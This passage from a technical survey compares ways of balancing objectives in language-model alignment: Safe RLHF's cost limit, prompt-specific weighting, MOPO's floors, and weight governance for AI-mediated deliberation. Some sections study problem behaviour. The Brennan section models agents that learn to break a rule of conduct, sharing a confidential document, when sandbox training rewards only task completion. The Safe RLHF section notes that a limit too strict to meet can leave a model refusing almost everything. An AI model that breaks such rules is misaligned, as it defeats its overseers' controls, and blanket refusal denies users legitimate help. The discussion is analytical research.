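People choose d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve the problem, training uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as the price of harm. At any moment the model trains on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ. This is a weighted sum with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness. The multiplier itself changes by the rule

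ln(new λ) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

where α is a step size and the average is a moving one over recent responses. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.1, d is 0 and the average cost is 2, so the model is over the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.2, λ becomes 1.22, and the weight on harmlessness goes from 0.50 to 0.55. If further training brings the average cost down to −1, ln λ falls by 0.12 to 0.08, λ drops to 1.08 and the weight to 0.52. While the model stays within the limit, the weight keeps shrinking, and training concentrates more and more on helpfulness.

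Limiting the average instead of every response lets some responses break the limit. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Or take the three outcomes from the start of this section, and suppose harmlessness must be at least 0.4. If this limit applies to every response, it rules out (1, 0), and the most helpful outcome left is (0.4, 0.4), which no weights would select. If it applies to the average, a model can produce (1, 0) 60% of the time and (0, 1) the rest of the time. That mixture averages 0.6 on helpfulness and exactly 0.4 on harmlessness, so training favors it over (0.4, 0.4), even though most responses have a harmlessness of zero.

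### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran the procedure three times, collecting new judgements and training new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful on the team's own test prompts, but 2.45% of the final model's.

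When people judged the answers, the final model's Elo rating, a score based on wins in head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of the time.

Three rounds of fresh data probably account for much of that improvement, so a comparison with fixed weights is better evidence that changing the multiplier during training helps. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward minus ν times cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare them with Alpaca-7B. Very low and very high values of ν improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the models trained with ν at 1 and 2 still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

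It isn't obvious why a moving weight should beat all the fixed ones, because if λ settles at some value, a model trained with that value from the beginning has the same target. The seven fixed values may have missed the right one, since the weight on harmlessness jumps from 0.50 to 0.67 between ν = 1 and ν = 2. The path may also matter, because a model that first learns to avoid harm and then concentrates on helpfulness can end up different from one trained on a fixed weight. The largest fixed values were also at a disadvantage because the formula for these models does not divide by 1 + ν, so a ν of 100 makes the rewards huge compared with the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

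The limit is also only as reliable as the cost model. In the last two rounds, the cost model's classification of answers as safe or unsafe matched the crowdworkers' labels about 85% of the time.

### What later work changed

Researchers still use the original update rule for λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text. Most later work is on making the limit more dependable.

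*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the limit on average cost an "expected safety constraint" and distinguishes it from the safety of a single response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within even the average limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee.

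Suppose 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The model appears to satisfy a limit of zero, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.004, so the true average could be above the limit. With 4,000 responses and the same figures, the bound falls to −0.05 and the model passes. This kind of guarantee accounts for sampling error, but not for harm that the cost model doesn't detect or prompts unlike those in the test.

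*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for breaking the limit instead of a multiplier that changes during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes how SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and how RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. RAD's constraint would catch a model that gives nine safe answers and one very harmful one.

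*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which leaves the base model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. This makes LARA's cost limit more like the weights in PARM, which also act on a frozen model. Safe RLHF instead builds the final balance into the model's parameters, so changing the limit requires retraining.

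### Choosing weights, a limit or a list of objectives

These systems leave different decisions to people.

| System | What people decide | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume method | The weights | How strongly to reward each batch |
| Gradient method | The objectives and how to score them | The weights |
| Tan and colleagues' method | The weights | When to discount a loss |
| Safe RLHF | What counts as harm, and the limit on its average | The weight on harmlessness |

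The gradient method requires the least human input, but it moves the decision about weights into the scoring rules, where it is less visible. Whoever writes those rules sets the units, which affect the weights. That may be acceptable for concise mathematics answers. It would be much harder to justify for helpfulness and harmlessness, because people disagree about how much a point of one is worth relative to a point of the other.

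A limit has a practical advantage over a weight, whose effect depends on the units of the cost score. If a new cost model triples every score, a limit of zero on the average cost still allows the same models, and λ settles at a third of its former value. A limit can also keep its meaning when developers move to a new base model, because training adjusts the weight to suit that model.

A limit such as "at most one harmful answer in fifty" is also easier to discuss than a weight of 0.8. But d is measured in the cost model's units, so engineers would have to train a model, count the harmful answers, adjust d and try again.

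The drawback of a limit is that it only distinguishes between models that meet it and models that don't. Once a model is within the limit, training doesn't reward it for becoming safer. If the limit is too strict to meet, λ keeps growing and the model may end up refusing almost everything. A weight avoids both problems because a gain on one objective can always make up for some loss on another.

The final value of λ could help people notice a badly chosen limit. If λ settles at 4, tightening the limit by one point of average cost would lower average reward by about four points. A group that had agreed on the limit could look at this trade-off, along with sample answers on either side of the limit, and decide whether to keep it. Dai and colleagues did not do this. The researchers chose the limit, and 70 crowdworkers labelled the answers using the 14 categories they were given.

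All four systems also apply the same weights or limit to every prompt at a given point in training, but Preference Orchestrator infers separate weights for each prompt.

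## Preference Orchestrator, a model that chooses weights for each prompt

The best argument for letting a model choose the weights is that people are bad at choosing them. Someone who asks for 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness usually can't say what answer those numbers should produce. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants advice on a sensitive political topic and has to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness before seeing any answers. Comparing two answers is much easier, and developers already have hundreds of thousands of these comparisons. Most users won't set weights at all, as *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2025) points out, so they need a default anyway.

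The right balance also depends on the question. Suppose that, for every prompt, a long answer scores 0.9 on completeness and 0.2 on concision, while a short one scores 0.4 and 0.8. The long answer has the higher weighted sum whenever completeness gets more than 6/11 of the weight. A patient who wants a diagnosis explained needs the long answer, and someone who asks the time in Tokyo needs the short one, so any fixed weight gives one of them the wrong answer.

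Methods such as Rewards-in-Context draw weights at random when they generate new training answers. Liu and colleagues object that this wastes computing on combinations that don't suit the prompt. For example, a heavy weight on humour rarely suits a medical question.

### From reward scores to weights

Preference Orchestrator is a small network that reads a prompt and returns a weight vector. Liu and colleagues, at Southeast University in Nanjing, assume that when annotators prefer an answer, it already strikes a good balance for its prompt. They build the training data in three steps:

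1. They take a comparison and keep the prompt and the preferred answer.
2. They score that answer with every reward model.
3. They turn the scores into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / [exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₖ/τ)]

The network, which starts from a language model called XLM-RoBERTa, then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

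Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and the temperature τ is 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are about (0.73, 0.27). Doubling the scale of both scores changes the weights to about (0.88, 0.12) for the same answer. The scale therefore affects the weighted sum twice, through the weights and through the scores themselves.

In the experiments τ was 0.1, which is equivalent to multiplying every score by ten. Scores of 2 and 1 then give the first objective 99.995% of the weight, and even a gap of 0.3 gives it 95%. Unless the scores are very close, the network learns to pick one objective for each prompt instead of balancing several.

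Similar prompts can have different target weights. Liu and colleagues' loss is then lowest when the network outputs the softmax of the average scores, so the network in effect learns how well preferred answers to each kind of question tend to score on each objective.

Liu and colleagues use the network in two ways. PRO-MORLHF is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, except that the network predicts separate weights for each training prompt. The finished model takes no weights as input. PRO-WIC writes the weights into the prompt. It first trains on existing answers labelled with their own softmax weights, then on new answers generated at the predicted weights instead of random ones. Users can set the weights, and the network supplies them if they don't.

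### What the theorem compares

Liu and colleagues also present a theorem that prompt-specific weights beat fixed ones. It supposes that every prompt x has truly optimal weights, w*(x). A model's gap is how far it falls short, under those weights, of the best possible model. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Any change in the weights changes the combined reward by at least a proportionate amount.
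- The training objective is strongly curved, so every departure from the best policy has a cost.
- The training objective never falls below some positive constant C.

With high probability, the gaps then satisfy

gap with fixed weights ≥ c · average of ‖w*(x) − w_fixed‖²

gap with predicted weights ≥ c · C² · O(log(1/δ)/N)

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails and c is a constant. The first line is informative. If half the prompts need (0.8, 0.2) and half need (0.2, 0.8), equal weights are off by a squared distance of 0.18 on every prompt, and no amount of training removes that error.

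The second line is also a lower bound, so it shows only that the gap is at least some amount that shrinks as N grows. The gap itself may not shrink, so the line does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap approaches zero.

An upper bound would not be enough either, because the proof assumes that the network's predictions approach the optimal weights, w*(x), as the data grow. The network trains on softmax weights, so more data brings its predictions closer to those. The proof would also have to show that the softmax weights are optimal.

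### Experiments with predicted weights

One set of tests used LLaMA-7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. At equal weights on the dialogue data, PRO-WIC scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.34 and 2.00. With humour as a third objective, PRO-WIC scored higher on harmlessness (0.47 against 0.03) and humour (1.03 against 0.65), but slightly lower on helpfulness (1.28 against 1.31). PRO-WIC also led on every score for the summaries.

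The researchers set the equal weights themselves in these comparisons, so the network could help only by choosing better weights during training. The results fit the claim that random weights waste training. But Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, while PRO-WIC puts weights there, which may explain part of the gap.

In the other tests, nobody supplied weights. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback with separate reward models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and GPT-4o judged the answers on three general benchmarks. WPO, in the last row, is a variant of DPO.

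| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 34.08% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward | 39.79% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 44.83% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Four rewards, predicted weights | 50.35% | 63.5% | 7.93 |
| WPO | 40.06% | 62.0% | 7.81 |

Predicted weights beat equal weights by 19 points on Arena-Hard. However, the equal-weights model did worse on that benchmark than the model trained only with supervised learning, which suggests that something else went wrong in its training. The lead over WPO is 1.5 points on the same benchmark. A useful check would be to give each prompt the weights predicted for some other prompt. If the results stayed the same, matching weights to prompts would not explain the gains.

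These benchmarks also provide little evidence about contested trade-offs. In Tsoi and Dönmez's tests, scores for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following correlated strongly with scores for helpfulness, and nearly everyone wants more of all four.

### What a preferred answer reveals about the weights

An answer can score high on an objective that deserves little weight for that prompt. For example, any sensible answer about photosynthesis is harmless, so it scores high on harmlessness, and the method gives harmlessness a large weight even though it hardly matters for the question. If every available answer to a hard question is poor, even the preferred one scores low on helpfulness, so the method gives helpfulness a small weight where the model most needs to improve.

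The long and short answers from the start of this section show when the inference works. The table uses a τ of 1.

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Scores (complete, concise) | Inferred weight on completeness | The same, after adding 1 to every concision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a diagnosis | Long | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Time in Tokyo | Short | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With the original scores, the inferred weights fall on the right sides of 0.545, so each person gets the answer they need. When 1 is added to every concision score, both get the short answer. But the addition doesn't change which answer is more concise, and a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so we can't tell from the data which column of weights is right.

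Subtracting each objective's average score over all prompts would help. A high score would then mean that preferred answers to this kind of prompt are unusually concise or funny, which reasonably suggests that people want that quality there. But a question about photosynthesis would still get a high weight on harmlessness if the dataset also contained many dangerous questions, because its answers would be safer than average.

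Preference Orchestrator ignores the rejected answer, which contains better evidence of the annotator's weights. An annotator who prefers the long explanation of a diagnosis gives up 0.6 points of concision for 0.5 points of completeness. If the annotator chooses by a weighted sum, completeness must have more than 54.5% of the weight. A constant added to every concision score cancels out of this calculation.

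### ArmoRM's gating network

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, had already used both the preferred and the rejected answer to learn weights for each prompt. They built ArmoRM, the reward model that later scored the answers in Tsoi and Dönmez's tests. ArmoRM rates a response on 19 objectives, and a small gating network reads the prompt and produces a weight for each objective. Training on ten datasets of comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusts the gating network so that the preferred answer's weighted sum exceeds the rejected one's.

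The orchestrator therefore gives more weight to the objectives that best predict the annotators' choices. On prompts that could easily lead to unsafe answers, these objectives should include safety. Two answers to a mathematics problem are usually equally safe, so safety doesn't explain why annotators preferred one, and the orchestrator gives more weight to qualities such as helpfulness.

Most of the 19 scores rose with length, so positive weights on them would have favoured long answers. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, choosing the multiple that brought that score's correlation with verbosity to zero.

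On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The single-score model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The largest gains were on difficult chat questions, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3, while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang and colleagues did not test the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so the gating network's share of the improvement is unknown.

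*reward-lens* (2026) later measured how deep in a network the score gap between two answers reaches half its final size. In Skywork, a single-score model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, as expected if the prompt changes the weights, though the two models also differ in other ways.

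Using rejected answers makes the inference sounder, but the gating network still learns from pooled choices. If most annotators prefer answers that leave out information a minority needs, as in the Pell Grant example, the network learns the majority's weights. ArmoRM and Preference Orchestrator also give the same weights to everyone who sends the same prompt. A chemist and a child who ask the same question about a reaction get the same balance unless the prompt reveals who they are.

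*MATO* (2026) gives the individual user more influence. It starts from the user's own weights and optimises them again while the model generates text. The original weights stay in the prompt as an anchor, but the adjusted weights control how the system combines the objectives' next-token probabilities.

### MOPO and floors instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean, and their method, MOPO (multi-objective preference optimization), does without such numbers. It maximises one primary objective and sets a floor under each of the others:

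maximise the win rate on the primary objective − τ · (distance from the reference model)

subject to: win rate on objective k ≥ bₖ, for every other objective

A win rate is the probability that annotators prefer the model's answer to a typical alternative on that objective. Multipliers that change during training enforce the minimum win rates, as in Safe RLHF. MOPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, without reward models. Estimates from limited data can be too high, so MOPO applies each minimum to a deliberately low estimate of the win rate.

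Nobody knows in advance which floors are achievable, so MOPO periodically resets them to a fraction of the model's earlier results. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the model wins 60% of comparisons on harmlessness. The floor is then 54%. If the win rate falls to that floor during training, the next floor is 48.6%. The pessimistic estimates counteract this decline, but the rule doesn't prevent it. The floors also depend on the model's past performance rather than on a standard that people have agreed on.

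In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, MOPO scored 0.48 on helpfulness and 0.46 on harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.40 and 0.42 at its best weights. With Mistral-7B, PARM led on helpfulness (0.48 to 0.45) and the two tied on harmlessness. With Zephyr-7B and three objectives, MOPO led on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17), but PARM was safer (0.23 to 0.17).

Users don't have to make a decision, but developers still choose the primary objective and the fraction that sets the floors. Each MOPO model also has one fixed trade-off. Agnihotri and colleagues varied the floor to trace out a front, whereas a PARM user only has to change the weights.

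### Learning trade-offs by selection

Preference Orchestrator assumes that old preference data already contains good trade-offs. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue more generally for learned trade-offs, based on which AI systems people keep and copy.

Their model has a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, such as a request to share a confidential document. A copy can complete the task by sending the document or follow a rule of conduct by withholding it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, and the others disappear.

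Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. If every copy always does the task, the population dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. If a share f does the task, growth over five typical generations, four rewarding the task and one rewarding conduct, is proportional to f⁴(1 − f), which is 0.031 when f is 0.5, 0.082 when it is 0.8 and 0.066 when it is 0.9. The best share is exactly 0.8. Brennan and colleagues prove in general that the fastest-growing population takes each action as often as the environment rewards it.

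They then compare two ways of setting f. A fixed linear policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_T·u_T − θ_C·u_C)))

Here u_T is how much is at stake in the task, u_C is how much is at stake in the rule, and the two θs are the weights. A learned policy instead counts outcomes separately for each kind of situation:

f = (α + times the task was rewarded) / (α + β + times the situation arose)

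The constants α and β represent the agent's disposition before it has any experience.

A large enough task reward can make the fixed policy break the rule. Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations, in 60 of which people never reward the task, and found that the best-fitting weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. With these weights, in a forbidden situation with u_C at 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5% of the time when u_T is 1, 29% when it is 3 and 97% when it is 5. The learned policy's formula doesn't include the stakes, so the value of the task doesn't affect how often it breaks the rule. With α and β at 1, it breaks the rule 1 time in 102 after 100 occasions on which people never rewarded the task.

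The learned policy overtook the best fixed weights only after about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations, its growth shortfall was about a fifteenth as large.

The comparison does not apply to every weighted sum. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on human data can make its trade-offs depend on the situation, which their fixed policy cannot. Their result also offers only partial support for Preference Orchestrator, because the learned policy counts which action people rewarded when two objectives conflicted, whereas Preference Orchestrator records how high the winning answer scored. The stakes therefore still affect its weights, since prompts whose preferred answers score very high on helpfulness also get a larger weight on helpfulness.

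### When learning wears off

An agent can unlearn a rule. Suppose it learns the rule from people and then trains in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. With α and β at 1, an agent with 100 lessons in good conduct needs 100 contrary ones before it breaks the rule at least half the time. But if someone checks one decision per encounter, a first violation becomes more likely than not within 12 encounters. With 1,000 lessons, the figures are 1,000 contrary lessons and 37 encounters, since the second grows only with the square root of experience. An agent that gives recent events more weight can lose its disposition to follow the rule within seven encounters, however long its earlier training.

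Small neural networks behaved similarly when they learned to predict which action would be rewarded. After 20,000 generations with human rewards and then 21 sandbox encounters per situation, a network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. Networks trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters per situation.

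For some rules, even a small chance of violation is too much. When people never reward the task, a learner that starts neutral breaks the rule an average of 4.5 times over 139 encounters, while a learner with a built-in prohibition never breaks it. But if the designer is mistaken and people reward the task 5% of the time, a population with the prohibition dies out after an average of 20 encounters.

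Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend that designers build in the prohibitions they are sure of and use learning for trade-offs they don't know in advance. They also want the people whose trade-offs an agent should follow to keep choosing after deployment which of its instances to copy. Otherwise, later training for task performance can gradually replace those people's judgments.

The recommendation to match reward frequencies is less secure than these because it depends on all copies succeeding or failing together. Brennan and colleagues point out that if each customer judges their own copy independently, it is best to always choose the action that is rewarded more often.

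The model also does not determine whose rewards should count. The reward frequency depends on who does the selecting, and a badly designed environment teaches bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct. If the selectors approve of sharing a document 80% of the time because they disagree, the fastest-growing population shares it 80% of the time, even though perhaps none of the selectors wants that policy.

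## A proposal to let participants in a deliberation govern the weights

Learning weights from past choices does not settle whose choices should count. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (May 2026), Wajdi Zaghouani of Northwestern University in Qatar proposes an answer for large public deliberations in which an AI system drafts statements for the group. Participants would help set limits on the weights, and human facilitators would adjust the weights within those limits. Zaghouani has not built the system or run an experiment.

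Deliberation is hard to run with many people because they have to take turns and skilled facilitators are scarce. Deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public discusses an issue, typically have 200 to 500 participants. A language model can read thousands of written contributions at once. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts group statements from participants' opinions and critiques, then picks the one a reward model predicts the group will endorse most. According to Zaghouani, more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Critics object that a system that maximises agreement can produce a shallow consensus and hide real conflicts of values. Zaghouani responds by also scoring statements on three other measures.

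### Four measures of a group statement

The program first sorts the contributions into clusters of similar views. A language model drafts several statements, and the program scores each one.

| Measure | Question behind it | How the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Will participants support the statement? | A reward model predicts their support |
| Coverage | Does every cluster's view appear? | For each cluster, the similarity of the best match between a clause and a contribution, combined across clusters |
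| Diversity | Do minority views appear? | The same similarities for minority clusters only, with more influence for salient ones |
| Erasure | Does the statement leave out important critiques? | For each critique flagged as important, 1 minus its similarity to the closest clause, weighted by salience |

A minority cluster is one of below-median size, or one that participants or facilitators have flagged as under-represented. Its salience depends on how small it is, how important participants say it is and how distinctive its topic is. The program selects the statement with the highest

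score = α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure

where the four weights add up to 1.

The measures overlap, so equal weights do not treat the clusters equally. If five clusters have different sizes, two of them are below the median and count as minorities. Suppose those two are equally salient, coverage treats all five alike, and coverage and diversity have the same weight. The same improvement in similarity then adds three and a half times as much to the score for a minority cluster as for any other cluster. The group may want this, but it cannot see the difference from the weights alone.

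Similarity is also a weak measure of how well a statement represents people's views. The program compares sentence embeddings, which are vectors that reflect what a text is about, and a claim and its negation often have similar embeddings. A statement that rejects free bus travel might therefore score well for representing the people who asked for it.

### Ranges, phases and a signed constitution

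Zaghouani proposes letting the weights change during a deliberation. Facilitators could put more weight on diversity in early rounds, when the group is exploring the issue, and more on endorsement in the final rounds, when it has to agree on a text. To limit this discretion, facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree before the deliberation begins on a range for each weight and the conditions for changing a weight. They would record the agreement in a signed "deliberation constitution".

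Suppose the program has to choose between two statements. Statement 1 is popular but says little about minority views, while statement 2 is less popular but more inclusive.

| | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Statement 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The next table shows the scores at three settings.

| Weight on endorsement | Weight on each other measure | Score of statement 1 | Score of statement 2 |
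|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

If the other three weights stay equal, statement 1 wins only when endorsement has more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 0.57. Statement 1 therefore can't win under a constitution that caps endorsement at 0.5, even though the cap is set before anyone drafts either statement.

The cap is not enough if facilitators can divide the remaining weight as they like. With 0.5 on endorsement and 0.5 on coverage, statement 1 wins by 0.70 to 0.65, because statement 2's advantage is smallest on coverage. The constitution would also need minimum weights on diversity and erasure. With the cap and a minimum of 0.15 on each, statement 2 wins by at least 0.025 at every permitted setting.

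The ranges also have to be compatible. If the constitution capped endorsement at 0.5 and each of the other measures at 0.15, no setting would be possible, because the weights could add up to at most 0.95.

Limits on the scores themselves would be more direct. Zaghouani suggests some, including a minimum similarity for every minority cluster and a maximum for total erasure. But the program would check them in the logs and report the results after each round. If it applied an erasure limit of 0.4 while choosing a statement, it would exclude statement 1 regardless of the weights. As with the limit on harm in Safe RLHF, participants could discuss such a limit without deciding how much endorsement makes up for a lost critique.

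### What a working version would need

Zaghouani proposes making the weights adjustable with a reward model like PARM, which guides a language model as it writes. But choosing among finished drafts doesn't require such a model, because once the program has scored the drafts, changing the weights only means recalculating a sum. A reward model conditioned on the weights would be useful for writing drafts that suit them, for instance if every draft in an exploratory round neglected the same minority.

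Choosing among several independent drafts may also work better than a more elaborate method. Zaghouani cites DeliberationBench, which tests systems of several language models that deliberate with one another. Picking the best of several answers outperformed the best of those systems by a factor of six and used less computation. Those systems differ from a PARM-style writer, but the result is a reason to try simple selection first.

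Developers who did want the conditioned model would have to collect comparisons for each measure, and these differ in difficulty:

- Endorsement comparisons have to come from participants. The model also has to predict support on topics it has not seen, since each deliberation has its own question.
- A program could label pairs for coverage, diversity and erasure by computing the formulas, but the reward model would then learn the flaws of the similarity scores. The alternative is to ask people, ideally members of the cluster concerned, which statement represents a view better.
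- Erasure needs reversed labels, so that the model learns to prefer the statement that omits less.

The reward model would also have to read the contributions as well as the draft, because a statement that covers one group's views may miss another's. With thousands of participants, the prompt would be very long. The PARM paper tests the model on ordinary chat prompts, with at most three objectives.

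Even if the labels contained no mistakes, a constitution written for the scoring formula would have a different effect in PARM, because PARM's training treats a weight as a share of the vote on each pair. Statement 1 beats statement 2 only on endorsement, so the trained model would prefer statement 1 whenever endorsement had more than 0.5 of the weight. If endorsement had 0.55 and the rest were divided equally, PARM would favour statement 1, while the formula would pick statement 2. Participants would need to know which system they were setting ranges for.

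Zaghouani also outlines an experiment with 750 participants that would cost $11,000 to $15,000. It would compare human facilitation, AI mediation like the Habermas Machine's, the full framework, and two versions of the framework that each lack one safeguard. None of these conditions isolates the weights, so even a clear success wouldn't show that governing them had helped. A better test would give some groups fixed weights, let facilitators choose the weights freely in others, and let participants set ranges for the weights in the rest.

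The planned sample would also provide less information than its size suggests. Zaghouani calculates that 64 people per condition would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference in endorsement and recommends 150. The calculation treats people as independent, but everyone in a group reacts to the same statement. If 150 people formed ten groups of 15, and a tenth of the variation in their ratings came from differences between groups, they would provide about as much information as 62 independent people.

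### Why the weights need the group's authority

The scores don't settle whether statement 1 or statement 2 is better. One would please more people and the other would leave out fewer critiques, and the weights determine which matters more. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that optimisation does not make a decision legitimate, because the result is best only for the goals somebody put in. The usual formulation starts from a decision-maker with a given set of options, and so avoids "thorny questions about who is in control".

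They find value judgements at every stage, including the choice of what to measure. For example, planners optimising a bus network may describe each bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Whether a bus has a wheelchair ramp would then have no effect on the result, whatever weights they chose.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, independent researcher Sarker (2026) makes a similar argument about companies and public bodies. Sarker calls weights "governance decisions, not hidden model parameters" and wants accountable authorities to approve them, review them periodically and test them for unequal effects on different groups. This framework is also conceptual, and Sarker has tried it only on synthetic data.

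The case for involving participants is especially strong in a deliberation, because the statement is made in their name. In Zaghouani's design, a random subset of participants reviews the statement, the system revises it, and the full group then votes. This vote doesn't replace a say over the weights, because the weights determine which text the group votes on. A majority might accept either of two possible statements rather than end with none, in which case whoever set the weights has chosen between them.

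People also need a way to challenge how the system has represented them. Zaghouani describes an imaginary deliberation on urban transport with 200 participants, 12 of whom want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause, the system offers three alternatives, and the participant picks one. Each participant could make three challenges per round, and people from under-represented clusters could make more. The system would also estimate which contributions influenced a clause, partly by removing a contribution and regenerating the clause.

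This procedure covers clauses but not weights. If facilitators had given diversity a weight of only 0.05, the 12 participants could get their clause reworded, but the next draft might neglect them again. A constitution could address this by letting a set share of participants demand a review of the weights. Zaghouani has a similar rule for statements, under which objections from, say, 20% of active participants would force the group to reconsider.

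Participants need a record of the weights to challenge them. Sarker recommends documenting who chose the weights, under what authority, and how often someone reviews them. Zaghouani's list of outputs to keep includes cluster maps, drafts, review logs and final statements, but not the weights behind each draft. Saving the weights would take almost no storage and would let anyone recalculate which draft would have won with different weights.

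### When participants disagree about the weights

People who disagree about the issue will probably disagree about the weights too, especially if they can guess which weights favour their side. They don't always have to agree, which partly solves the problem. In the example, participants who want weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on endorsement, with the rest divided equally, all get statement 2. A range of weights can include all of their positions.

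When participants do have to settle on one set of weights, their problem is closely related to budget aggregation, which is studied in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In budget aggregation, each voter proposes how to divide a budget of 1 among several projects, and a rule combines the proposals. A proposed division has the same form as a weight vector.

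The simplest rule is to average the proposals, but *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) gives an example of a voter manipulating the average by exaggerating. Suppose three participants each choose weights for Zaghouani's measures and divide whatever they don't put on endorsement equally among the other measures.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weight on endorsement | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
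| Weight if Ana exaggerates | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Ana's exaggeration raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6, which is enough to make statement 1 win. It has no effect on the median.

Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 1. Suppose Ana puts 0.7 on endorsement, Ben puts 0.7 on coverage, Chloe puts 0.7 on diversity, and each puts 0.1 on every other measure. The median is then 0.1 on every measure, for a total of only 0.4. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) solves this with a family of rules called moving-phantom mechanisms. They add artificial votes, called phantoms, to the real votes on each measure, take the median, and move the phantoms until the medians add up to 1. One such rule would raise the weights on endorsement, coverage and diversity to 0.3 each and leave erasure at 0.1, because nobody asked for more.

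Under any of these rules, no voter can bring the result closer to their ideal division by misreporting it. With only two projects, the family includes every rule that has this property, treats voters alike, treats projects alike, and produces a result that doesn't jump when a vote changes slightly.

However, the rules differ in how they treat minorities. Suppose Ana and Ben want all the weight on endorsement, and Chloe wants all of it on diversity. The rule from the previous example, which *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes as minimising voters' total dissatisfaction, puts everything on endorsement. Another rule in the family, Independent Markets, gives two thirds to endorsement and one third to diversity. *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation* (2023) calls a rule proportional if, when each voter wants the whole budget to go to one project, each project's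 share of the budget equals its share of the voters. A deliberation that aims to protect minorities has good reason to choose a proportional rule, but someone has to choose the rule, and a majority might prefer the one that minimises total dissatisfaction.

The guarantee against misreporting also assumes that voters want to minimise the total difference between their ideal weights and the chosen ones across all the measures. Participants in a deliberation may care much more about which statement wins. If they already know the candidate statements, they may have reason to report whatever weights would favour their preferred one. This is a good reason to agree on the ranges before anyone drafts a statement, as Zaghouani proposes. Agreeing early helps less when people already know that they belong to a small minority, because they can predict that a high weight on endorsement will hurt them.

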